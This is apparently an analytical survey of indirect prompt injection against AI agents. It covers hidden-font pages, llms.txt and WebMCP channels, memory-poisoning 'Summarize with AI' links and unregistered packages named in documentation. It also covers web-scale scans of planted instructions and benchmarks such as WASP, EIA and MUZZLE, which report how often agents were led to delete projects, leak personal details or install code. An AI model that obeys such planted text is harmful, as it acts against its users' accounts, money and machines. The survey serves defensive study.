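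The code of Paz's page was mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game. The browser shrank this text to one pixel and drew it in the background colour. The rest looked like gibberish in the code, but visitors saw it as instructions that would give an attacker control of their computer. In December 2025, he asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and none detected the danger.

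Paz tested only assistants that read a page's code without rendering it, though he says every AI system is vulnerable. An agent working from screenshots would receive the same words as the user. The attack deceives the user, and the assistant's answer makes the deception more convincing. This isn't prompt injection, because the model receives no instruction. Contributors to a site normally can't load a font, so in practice the attacker has to own the page.

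According to Paz, only Microsoft fully addressed the problem. Most of the other companies said it was outside the scope of their security programmes, partly because it relied on social engineering.

### Comparing the code with the rendered page

A defender can detect words shown only to the visitor or passed only to the model by rendering the page, reading the image with text-recognition software and comparing the result with the text the model would receive. This comparison doesn't need a separate rule for each hiding method, such as the transparent text, clipped text, undisplayed elements and malicious fonts listed in *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts in documents.

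A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. Honest sites use image descriptions and screen-reader labels to help blind visitors, and they hide menus until someone opens them. If a defender removed all such text, an agent that relies on the accessibility tree might no longer be able to identify what a button does.

A simpler defence is to clean the page before the model reads it. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested this with older open models on 6,200 pages written to resemble social media. The table shows how often the models followed the planted instructions.

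| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Hidden elements and risky attributes removed | Invisible characters removed | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

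The last column also includes a rule requiring the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence it writes. Visible instructions made up 49% of the attacks that still succeeded. About half the pages in the collection had visible instructions, which this kind of cleaning is meant to leave in place.

Comparing a page's code with what appears on the screen doesn't catch visible persuasion, because a false claim that a hotel is the best in the city reads the same in both. Nestaas and colleagues point out that catching it could require checking whether the claim is true. Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a ranking that only one page supports, though they didn't test this. An attacker could respond by publishing several pages that agree, as in the test by Chen and colleagues.

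## Instructions that sites publish for AI agents

Site owners also openly publish instructions for machines. They have long used robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit, and newer channels give AI agents directions, contact points and functions to call. An agent that uses these channels takes guidance from a page's owner, and an attacker who owns a page wants the agent to do the same there.

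### Four open channels

| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site's operator | Crawlers that choose to honour it | Which parts of the site automated visitors may fetch |
| llms.txt | The operator, often through a plugin, or anyone who can publish files at a path on the site | Mainly coding agents looking for documentation | A summary of the site and links to its main pages |
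| Directives in headers or page text | The operator, and contributors in the text they supply | Any agent whose page representation includes them | Anything |
| WebMCP tools | The operator, and any outside script that runs directly in the page | Browser agents that support WebMCP | Functions, with names, descriptions and labels |

An operator can't enforce robots.txt, because crawlers can ignore it. Khodayari and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that LLM-based agents don't obey it consistently. Even companies that sell crawler controls often don't mention AI in their own robots.txt files. In June 2026, webhosting.today (2026) checked 736 companies in and around the web-hosting industry and found a "near-total silence" about AI.

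Howard's *The /llms.txt file, v2* (2024, revised August 2026) proposes a short guide that agents could read instead of extracting the same information from HTML. Estimates of adoption depend heavily on the sample. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that 11.7% of about 4.9 million requests for the file returned text. It also cites estimates of 2% from the Web Almanac and 28% from Ahrefs.

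Few machines seem to read llms.txt files. In the Ahrefs study, 97% of the files had received no requests, and Semrush saw no visits from four major AI crawlers in two months of one site's logs. Howard says coding agents use the files most, to find software documentation. Agents would therefore rarely read an injection in the llms.txt of an ordinary small site, but they could read one on a popular documentation site much more often.

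Howard's design also lets an author who controls only one path on a shared host, such as GitHub Pages, publish their own llms.txt there. If the host has a general file too, Howard tells agents to use the more specific one.

*Proposal for inline LLM instructions in HTML based on llms.txt*, published by the web-hosting company Vercel in August 2025, proposes putting instructions in the page itself, inside a script element of a type that browsers ignore. This hides them from visitors but leaves them readable to a model that processes the HTML. Vercel uses this method on the error page that appears when an agent opens a protected preview of a customer's site. The instructions point the agent to Vercel's access tools and tell it to get any access token from the user. Vercel says this worked right away, without any arrangement with AI companies, but gives no success rate. Site operators also put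 instructions in HTTP headers, including many of the blunt orders that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

With WebMCP, a hotel could register a function for choosing dates, and an agent would call it instead of clicking through a calendar. Developers can now test WebMCP on live sites in a Chrome trial, but Lumar's *WebMCP* cites a July 2026 survey that found almost no deployment outside demonstrations. StudioMeyer (2026) reports that no mainstream agent called such tools directly in May. Both sources are vendors' pages, and Lumar notes that nobody has measured adoption independently. According to PPC Land, Google has promised WebMCP support in Gemini in Chrome but has not given a date.

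### Labels that the site writes itself

Chrome for Developers (2026) describes two attacks through WebMCP in its guidance for agent builders. In one, the site's owner hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. In the other, an honest site's tool returns text that includes a malicious user comment. The first normally requires an attacker-owned page, while the second requires only third-party-writable content.

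A companion guide for site owners, also from Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends labeling tools that return untrusted content, tools that take consequential actions such as transferring money, and tools that are read-only. These labels help an honest shop protect its customers from malicious reviews, but they are much less useful against a malicious owner, who can label a purchasing tool as read-only.

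The guide for agent builders advises them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. An agent that skips confirmation for tools labeled read-only would then let the page's owner decide when the user is asked to confirm an action. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that agents' plans were highly sensitive to tool names, descriptions and labels, including the read-only label, and to the timing of changes to the tools.

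### A test of scope

One way to separate guidance from attacks is by scope. A site may tell an agent how to use the site itself, but it may not tell the agent what to do with the user's other accounts or money, or try to shape the user's opinions of rivals. Vercel's note passes this test because it explains how to open pages that Vercel hosts and leaves the user to supply the token. The Reddit comment fails because it sent Comet to its user's Gmail.

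Chrome's guidance partly supports this rule by advising agent builders to restrict an agent to origins relevant to the user's task. This restriction would protect most of the user's other accounts, but it wouldn't prevent a bad purchase on the same site or a biased answer. The rule is clear for some of the following four requests but not for others.

A site's request to be cited is legitimate if the agent has used the page, because it concerns how others use the site's own text. The owner oversteps by also trying to exclude other sources. Khodayari and colleagues found one site with hundreds of pages containing instructions for models to cite the page as authoritative and trust nothing else. An agent that has used such a page could reasonably cite it, but should ignore the instructions to treat it as authoritative and distrust other sources.

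The rule is less clear about requests to add safety notes. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found instructions to remind users to check facts for themselves, and classed them as helpful guidance. Read strictly, the rule gives the site's owner no say in what the agent tells its user, but an agent summarising a page about a medicine should still pass on a warning about overdoses. It can treat the note as information and report it, with its source, if it bears on the user's question. It could handle a warning about a competitor's product in the same way, but would need to check the claim first, because invented hazards were so effective in the LocalGems tests.

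Under this rule, an agent does not act on a site's request to buy a licence key, because the money is the user's. Some software does require a licence, so the owner must be able to state the price. The agent can then report that price to the user, unless the user has already authorised the purchase. An agent following this rule would have reported the $3 fee on the fake Python library page instead of paying it.

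A ban on summarising is the hardest case to judge. It seems acceptable because it concerns the site's own text, but it can work against the user. A dishonest shop could use one to stop an agent from mentioning the shop's refund terms. A site owner has a stronger claim to control a crawler that copies the whole site than to control an agent that summarises one page its user has already opened.

Agents also can't assume that a ban reflects the site's policy. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that denied access to its crawler. It checked the robots.txt rules of 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler outright, though some excluded a few paths. Other bans are too broad. One template in Khodayari and colleagues' collection denies AI systems permission to use any earlier content, which could include text from other sites.

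The rule therefore works better as a limit on which of a site's instructions an agent may follow than as a list of those it must follow. It also assumes that the site's owner wrote the instruction. The instruction in Eve's review, described earlier, concerned only the shop's own site, but it wasn't the shop's guidance because the shop didn't write it.

Another possible test is whether the instructions are given openly. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who had hidden instructions for AI models in a court filing by putting them in three-point white type. Search Engine Journal quotes the judge's reasoning that people who try to influence a decision should do so openly, so that the other side can respond. The judge held that the concealment was improper even though the attempt had failed.

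Scope separates useful web instructions from malicious ones better than openness does, although courts have good reason to insist on openness. Vercel's useful note is invisible to ordinary visitors, while the demand for money on the fake library page was visible to humans too.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Many sites have a button that opens an AI assistant and asks it to summarise the page. The button is a link, and the site's owner can write the prompt into its address. Microsoft (2026) found companies adding instructions to this prompt that told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant stored these instructions in its memory, they could affect answers to unrelated questions weeks later.

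Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and identified at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for an AI assistant to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools, including a software package with ready-made code for buttons that carry such prompts.

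The count covers links that appeared in email, so it doesn't show how many websites have these buttons. Microsoft gives no success rate. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's protections include filtering known injection patterns and letting users view and delete stored memories. It advises users to check where a button leads before clicking it, and gives security teams search queries for finding such links in their organisations' email and chat messages.

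Unlike text planted on a page for an agent to read, this prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a system that treats web content as untrusted but user input as trusted may let it through. The user wanted a summary but never agreed to the rest of the prompt.

Microsoft also warns about third-party-writable content. Many of these companies' sites have comments or forums, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust comments there that the company didn't write.

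### Documentation for coding agents

Coding agents often have to follow a site's instructions, because software documentation tells them which packages to install. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. They found 120 sites with an llms.txt or llms-full.txt file that named at least one code package or domain nobody had registered. An llms-full.txt file contains the full text of the pages that an llms.txt file only links to.

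The researchers registered a few of the missing names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first response from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. Records of which program started each installation showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. The researchers couldn't count agents that read the files and declined to install anything, so the experiment shows that the attack works but not how often.

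Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection in a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post. The vendor can write the instruction in good faith, but it becomes dangerous if someone else claims the package or domain name it refers to. An attacker only has to register that name and needs no access to the vendor's site.

The scope rule doesn't help much here. Installing a package changes the user's machine, not the vendor's site, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid it. But a coding agent that refused all installation instructions would be nearly useless. It would be more practical to check whether the named package exists, whether it belongs to the vendor, and how long its current owner has had it.

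Generated files could create a similar problem. About two-thirds of the files in Common Crawl's collection came from templates, mostly those of plugins and website builders. One popular plugin, All in One SEO, generates the file by default (webhosting.today, 2026). Its files contain a median of 138 links, so they are more like a list of the site's pages than a hand-picked guide. If some of those pages are forum threads or sellers' listings, their titles could put a stranger's words into a file that agents treat as the operator's own. Nobody appears to have documented such an attack.

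### Policing directives or teaching obedience

Supporters of a standard channel can argue that it makes directives easier to police, because files at a predictable address are easy to collect and compare. Common Crawl searched its 584,107 files for instructions to models, using lists of words and phrases. It found 3,793 with mild steering, such as requests to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional instructions, such as telling a model never to mention competitors. Ten matched patterns typical of severe injections, but only four of those were genuine, and they appeared to be jokes or security tests. These counts are minimums, since word lists miss unexpected phrasing.

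A scan like this also works only if the scanner and the agent receive the same file, which cloaking can prevent. webhosting.today found that the specification had no rules for signing or sanitising the files. It also cites a demonstration in which a one-line check of the visitor's identity was enough to feed AI crawlers false content.

One argument against such channels is that they teach agents to obey pages. Hertz told Schneier's source that agents treat vendors' documentation as ground truth and that the humans supervising them don't question it either. Training a model to follow llms.txt makes it more useful on honest sites, but also makes it easier for attackers to steer it from their own sites. But Vercel's note worked without special training, which suggests that models already follow instructions on a page when they seem helpful for the task.

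The argument that a standard channel makes instructions easier to police would be stronger if agents treated text outside that channel purely as information. Neither Howard nor Vercel proposes this, and Vercel's format would let owners put instructions on any page. An agent that accepts instructions from both the standard channel and individual pages gives an attacker one more place to write them, and auditors can't find them all by checking a single file.

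## What scans of the public web have found

Researchers have to search web pages themselves to find instructions outside a standard file. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (individual site names such as shop.example.com). The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 crawl from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and searched every page and its headers for them. Many matches were false positives, because tutorials, source code and news articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and placement, labelled whole groups where they could, and checked the rest one by one. They accepted every match in a header as genuine, since such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

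Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI. They appeared on 9,676 pages (about eight in a million) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). The researchers call these figures a lower bound, because a phrase list misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images.

### Who wrote the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by author. First-party content is the site operator's own.

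| Author | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Injections per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator (first-party content) | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 (77.4%) | 179 (62.8%) | 54 |
| Business or contributor on a platform (hosted-party content) | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 (21.3%) | 25 (8.8%) | 85 |
| Ordinary user (user content) | 220 (1.8%) | 127 (1.3%) | 81 (28.4%) | 3 |

Operators rank first whether one counts injections, pages or hosts. An operator can put an instruction on every page of a site by changing one template or server setting. Users rank last by injections and pages but second by hosts, because their comments are scattered, with two or three on each affected site. A job board, by contrast, can carry hundreds of adverts from different employers under one host name.

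The researchers therefore suggest counting operators by host and contributors of hosted-party content by page, because each page often has a different author. That would reverse the order, with 179 operators and as many as 2,058 contributors. But nobody has counted the writers themselves, and one contributor can post many pages. In the researchers' wider collection, a request for a story on some topic appeared on 1,463 pages of only two hosts.

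Part of the operators' lead also comes from HTTP headers, which held 5,408 of their injections. Contributors can't set headers, and most agents don't pass them to the model. Without headers, the operators' share falls to 65%, while hosted-party content rises to 32% and user content to 3%. These shares are more relevant to an agent that reads the page but not the raw response.

None of these figures measures the share of attacks that come from attacker-owned pages, because first-party content also includes the many honest sites whose owners left messages for AI crawlers.

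### What the writers wanted

To study the injections' aims, the researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. An injection could have more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless nonsense |
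| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't copy this text or train on it |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in a form or post, which exposes the writer as an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something unrelated |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite this page or write a positive review |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

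Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both. One example orders the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Much of the "offensive" disruption therefore probably comes from site owners trying to spoil their text for scrapers.

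One template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half the total. The counts for this template almost match those for the header name X-LLM, so one operator or one piece of software may be responsible for all of these hosts.

Few of the injections could have harmed an agent's user much. Nine of the 13 data-theft attempts sought only the developer's instructions, and the other four sought secrets such as keys. Another 157 injections, classified as disruption, contained commands to, for example, delete files or databases. Promotional injections were more common, but 542 of them demanded citations and appeared on only two hosts. The researchers didn't break down the injections' aims by who wrote them, so their data don't show whether promotional text, for instance, comes mainly from operators or from sellers.

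### Placement, persistence and popularity

About 70% of the injections were in parts of the response that browsers never display: 7,887 in headers, 1,996 in structured data, 675 in code comments and 221 in metadata. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 injections were hidden by the styling methods described earlier and 236 were visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load.

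Most of the hidden text must have come from people who could edit a page's code, because commenters usually can't hide text this way. A defence that removes only hidden text would therefore work better against site owners than against commenters.

To see how long injections last, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive.

| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages that already had an injection |
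|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% |
| 6 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 66% |

These figures cover only injections that were still online in October 2025, so they don't show how long a typical injection survives. A comment that a moderator deleted within a day had almost no chance of entering the sample. The January check followed injections forward in time, and about a third of those in page elements had gone within roughly three months. The researchers mention deactivated listings, changed forms and removed content as possible reasons. Text from contributors may therefore disappear much sooner than the archive figures suggest.

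The rate of injections was low among the 10,000 most visited domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. The exceptions were job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, where even some popular sites had elevated rates. The researchers suggest economic motives as the reason, though outsiders also write much of the content on job boards and shopping sites.

### How often models obeyed

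In the compliance test described at the start of this report, the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

| Models | Runs | Followed the planted text | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 models) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium (5 models) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large (3 models) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed (GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

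The three small models account for 50 of the 81 successful injections. They followed the injected instructions in 8% of runs on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

The 100 prompts in the test were all different, so a joke from one blog counted as much as a template found on hundreds of hosts. The rates therefore describe the variety of prompts on the web, not the mix an agent would usually encounter. The models also only wrote summaries, so the test did not measure whether a model that adopts a silly writing style when told to would also send money.

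### Google's scan

Google and the security company Forcepoint each published a report in the same week of April 2026, according to Help Net Security. Google searched several of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which contain 2 to 3 billion pages each, for common injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and had people check the results.

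Google sorted what it found into pranks, helpful guidance, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, data theft and destruction. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste their resources. The commands to delete files were simple, and Google thought they were unlikely to work. Google found few attempts at data theft, and hardly any used the methods that researchers had published in 2025. Most of the writers seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

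Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. In its headings, Google uses the word "malicious" only for data theft and destruction. The closest categories in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, theft and commands, total 170 injections. If Google started from a similar count, a 32% rise would mean about 54 more cases, and a few site owners could add that many by repeating a joke across their pages.

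Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work. The forecast is reasonable, but it rests more on these changes than on the 32% figure.

### Forcepoint's and Unit 42's cases

The security companies describe individual cases in more detail. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten planted instructions that Forcepoint found on live sites.

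| What the instruction was meant to do | Cases | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Send money to the writer | 2 | Code comment, metadata |
| Make the model refuse to answer | 2 | Hidden element, code comment |
| Promote a site or its author | 2 | Hidden elements |
| Manipulate the model's output | 1 | Hidden element |
| Steal an API key (a password for software) | 1 | Code comment |
| Send the agent to an administration page | 1 | Code comment |
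| Delete files | 1 | Visible text |

Sewani doesn't identify who wrote the instructions. Nine of the ten were in places that normally only someone with access to the page's code can edit. The tenth, which was visible, could have come from a contributor, though Sewani suggests the attacker either didn't mind people seeing it or expected nobody to look.

He treats all ten as attacks, which is too strong for several of them. One of the refusal cases also includes a request for a poem about corn, and the other is labelled as AI humour. A promotional case has an instruction to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. The API-key case includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the secret that players look for in hacking contests, so the page may have been a puzzle.

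Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their injections. But they say their data doesn't show coordination, and people copying a well-known phrase from a blog post would produce the same pattern. Sewani describes one of his cases, a redirect to another site, as among the most widely used kinds. Khodayari and colleagues found a template matching his description 1,262 times, all on a single host.

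Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes twelve cases besides the ad-review scam. Several are attempts to take money by getting an agent to buy $45 running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Others are instructions to delete a database, reveal a company's contacts, rate a job candidate as extremely qualified or praise a spa in Costa Rica. Site owners appear to be responsible for nearly all of them. The PayPal site is also in Sewani's list, so the two reports aren't fully independent. According to the text on the shoe page, the purchase is part of a test, so it's hard to tell whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it.

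In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of the instructions were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past a moderation system. Unit 42 doesn't give the total behind these percentages, and the ad-review page alone held 24 attempts. If Unit 42 counted prompts instead of pages, that page could account for much of the 9.5%.

Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, but only 1.5% of injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were confirmed as visible. Part of the difference is that half of that collection was in headers, which Unit 42's categories don't include. Even among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues could still find in page elements, though, only 8% were visible. The rest of the gap is hard to explain because Unit 42 uses data from its company's security products and doesn't say how it decided what was visible.

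Neither company reports a confirmed victim. The two campaigns Zscaler found combined planted instructions with search poisoning, and they look more like organised crime than most of these cases do.

### What the scans miss

Crawls and phrase lists have gaps that don't affect owned and contributed sources equally.

| What the scans miss | Why | Source they undercount |
|---|---|---|
| Most social media | Platforms block crawlers or require a login | User content |
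| Other pages behind logins | The crawler has no account | Mostly user and hosted-party content |
| Cloaked pages | The server sends the crawler a harmless version | Attacker-owned pages |
| Most advertisements | Scripts usually load them after the page's source arrives | External content |
| Short-lived text | The crawler visits only occasionally | Mostly user and hosted-party content |
| Persuasion without tell-tale phrases | The phrase list has nothing to match | All sources, probably contributed content most |

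Common Crawl's limited coverage of social media affects the 1.8% figure most. It skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes many places where people post. A scan of its archive would probably miss a comment like the one that hijacked Comet on Reddit. Excluding headers, the scan found 4,323 injections from operators and 220 from users. The true numbers would be equal if the scan had missed about 95% of users' injections and none of the operators'. That is possible, given how much social media the archive leaves out, but no one has published a count that would test it.

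Web crawls can miss many injections in CVs, because applicants usually send their CVs straight to an employer's hiring system. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 CVs, or nearly 2,000. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting job candidates in their whole collection.

Cloaking biases the comparison the other way, because only someone who controls the server can do it. A site that shows an instruction only to OpenAI's page reader, as Tenable's did in its test, would appear harmless in all of these crawls. The scans catch only owners who didn't hide from crawlers, which may be one reason the collected prompts are so crude.

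Khodayari and colleagues' breakdown by author has no category for advertisements. An archived copy of a news page usually contains the script that requests an advertisement but not the advertisement itself, which can differ for each visitor. The absence of planted advertisements from these crawls is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

The scans miss persuasive text in both owned and contributed content. Germain's invented hot dog contest and the fake safety complaints in the LocalGems tests contain no commands to an AI, so no phrase list would catch them. The scans probably miss more contributed content than owned content for this reason. Contributors usually have to write where moderators and other readers can see the text, and an ordinary-looking recommendation is more likely to stay up than a command to a machine. Owners can hide a command in their site's code, which the scans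 search.

Phrase lists can also count harmless text as injection. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. That note would meet the criterion Khodayari and colleagues used, which was whether a passage functions as an instruction to a model.

Google said it would cover social media in a separate study but doesn't appear to have published one by early October 2026. No comparable scan of whole pages seems to have come out in the second half of the year. Common Crawl's search of llms.txt files from July 2026 is more recent, but it covered only one type of file, which few agents read.

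## Where benchmarks place injections

The instructions that crawls find are mostly crude, so they are poor evidence of how an agent would handle text from a skilled attacker. To test this, researchers write their own text, put it on a test site and run an agent there. The place where they put the text, called the injection slot, determines how much the attacker can write and often whether the agent reads it.

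Most researchers make sure the agent sees the injection. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, built 200 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of mock websites that the AdInject study also used. The attacker is a seller or forum user who can add one piece of text, or slightly alter one image, in their own listing or post. The agent starts on the page with that listing or post instead of the homepage, because agents take different routes through a site and the researchers reasoned that a success rate would be meaningless if the agent never saw the attack.

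Other papers give the attacker different access or choose the injection's location differently. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) gives the attacker an ordinary account on a forum or code host. *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack; Liao, Mo et al., 2024) lets the attacker edit the page's source code. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi et al., 2025) uses comments, reviews and advertisements, and assumes that the attacker can get them onto heavily visited pages. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines websites and a desktop computer in one test environment, and the tester sets the injection's text and location in a configuration file. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer et al., 2026) uses a program that automatically searches for good places to put an injection.

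| Test | Attacker | What the attacker can write | Where the agent starts | How it meets the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | User with an ordinary account | A post or issue, and comments | On the page with the text | The test leads it there |
| Adversarial VisualWebArena tasks | Seller or forum user | One text or one altered image | On the page with the text or image | The test leads it there |
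| EIA | Malicious developer, or whoever compromised the site's code | Any HTML, including invisible fields and scripts | On the altered page, about to fill in a field | The test leads it there |
| Mind the Web | Commenter, reviewer or advertiser | Visible text or images | Varies with the user's task | The researchers assume a busy page |
| RedTeamCUA | Set for each scenario | Set for each scenario | Set for each scenario | Depends on the scenario |
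| WAInjectBench | Site owner or malicious user | Text and images from earlier attacks | No browsing agent | A detector receives each sample directly |
| MUZZLE | Ordinary user, who may also run a website | Posts, comments and listings, plus pages of their own | At the start of the user's task | The agent must come across it |
| Harness Matters | Someone who can edit the page | Form text, hidden text, labels and links | On a prepared task page | The text is in a fixed place on that page |

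WAInjectBench, by Liu and colleagues, tests prompt injection detectors on 991 malicious passages from five kinds of attack and 2,707 harmless ones. The detectors caught many of the attacks that contained explicit instructions but largely missed the 390 that didn't. A detector's score doesn't show how often an agent would encounter such attacks or whether it would obey them.

### WASP: an ordinary account

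Evtimov and colleagues thought that earlier tests gave the attacker too much power. They used copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss bugs in threads called issues. Each test has five steps:

1. A user with an account on the site gives the agent a simple request, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue or commenting on a post.
2. The attacker creates an issue or post of their own. They can't change the page's layout, add pop-ups or edit anyone else's comments.
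3. The test sends the agent to that page. The attacker's text claims that the agent must visit another page on the site before it can finish the user's request.
4. On the second page, the agent is supposed to carry out the attacker's task, such as deleting the user's project, giving the attacker access to it, or changing the email address on the account.
5. The researchers record whether the agent started the attacker's task and whether it finished. To judge the start, another model reads the agent's reasoning and actions. To judge the finish, a fixed rule checks the final state of the site.

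The attacker has 12 possible goals on the code host and nine on the forum. The researchers combined each goal with two user requests and two ways of delivering the instruction, for 84 tasks per agent. The table gives results for runs with no added warning to the model.

| Model | What the agent read | Started the attacker's task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% |
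| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between the last two columns is still informative. OpenAI's o1 began the attacker's task in 72 of the 84 tests but finished it in only 14. Most of the attacker's goals needed several correct steps in a row. The researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it often took a step towards the attacker's goal, then went back to the user's request or clicked something irrelevant.

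Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" and expect it to fade as agents improve. The agents were weak even without an attack, with o1 completing 21% of ordinary tasks on the same two sites and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completing 2%. But general ability doesn't fully explain the differences in how many attacks they completed. GPT-4o, reading the same accessibility tree as o1, completed 19% of ordinary tasks but only one attack, while o1 completed 14. The software around the models may also have mattered, because it let o1 keep up to three earlier observations while GPT-4o saw only the current page.

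Later papers often quote WASP's rates for partial success instead of its rates for completing the attacker's task. *When Bots Take the Bait* gives WASP's result as "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", without mentioning that agents seldom finished the attacker's task. Liu and colleagues give a success rate of up to 97.6%, higher than the 86% maximum for partial success in WASP's abstract.

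### EIA: an altered page

Liao and colleagues studied an attacker who can change a site's code, such as a dishonest developer or someone who has tampered with a code library that an honest developer uses. The attacker adds an invisible copy of a form field, labelled as the right place for a detail such as the recipient's name. If the agent types there, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the field, and the agent carries on with its task.

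"EIA: Environmental Injection Attack on Generalist Web Agents for Privacy Leakage" tests agents on 177 single steps from recorded tasks on real websites. Each step involves a personal detail, and the test starts with the agent already on the altered page, about to enter what the attacker wants. The best version of the attack stole the detail in up to 70% of cases. The models tested, GPT-4V and two open models, are now very old.

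Evtimov and colleagues object that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. The objection holds for much of EIA. The attack relies on a script that monitors what the agent types, and such a script could usually read the genuine field instead.

In EIA, the attacker also tried to get the user's whole request, such as where they want to fly, when, and with which email address. This is a better reason to worry about agents than the first target, because only the agent has the whole request and an ordinary malicious script can't read it. The attack never worked with invisible text, since this agent chose its next action from a screenshot. When Liao and colleagues made the text faintly visible, the attack worked in 16% of cases with GPT-4V.

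EIA's 70% and WASP's 16.7% measure very different attacks. EIA's attacker controls the page and needs the agent to type into one wrong field, while WASP's attacker can only post content and needs the agent to complete a chain of actions. Neither figure includes the chance that an agent reaches the page.

### MUZZLE: slots along the agent's path

Syros and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide where the text goes. Their program works on a set of linked test sites, as follows:

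1. It runs the agent on the user's task, with no attack, and records every page element the agent reads or uses.
2. It ranks those elements as possible slots. An element scores well if the agent is likely to see it, an ordinary user can write there, and it has room for the text without cutting it off.
3. It puts a placeholder in the best slot and runs the task again, to find out where the placeholder appears in the model's input.
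4. It writes an instruction to fit that context, tries versions on the model alone, and puts a promising one on the site.
5. It runs the whole task. If the text never reached the model, it moves to the next slot. If the model read the text and ignored it, it rewrites the text.

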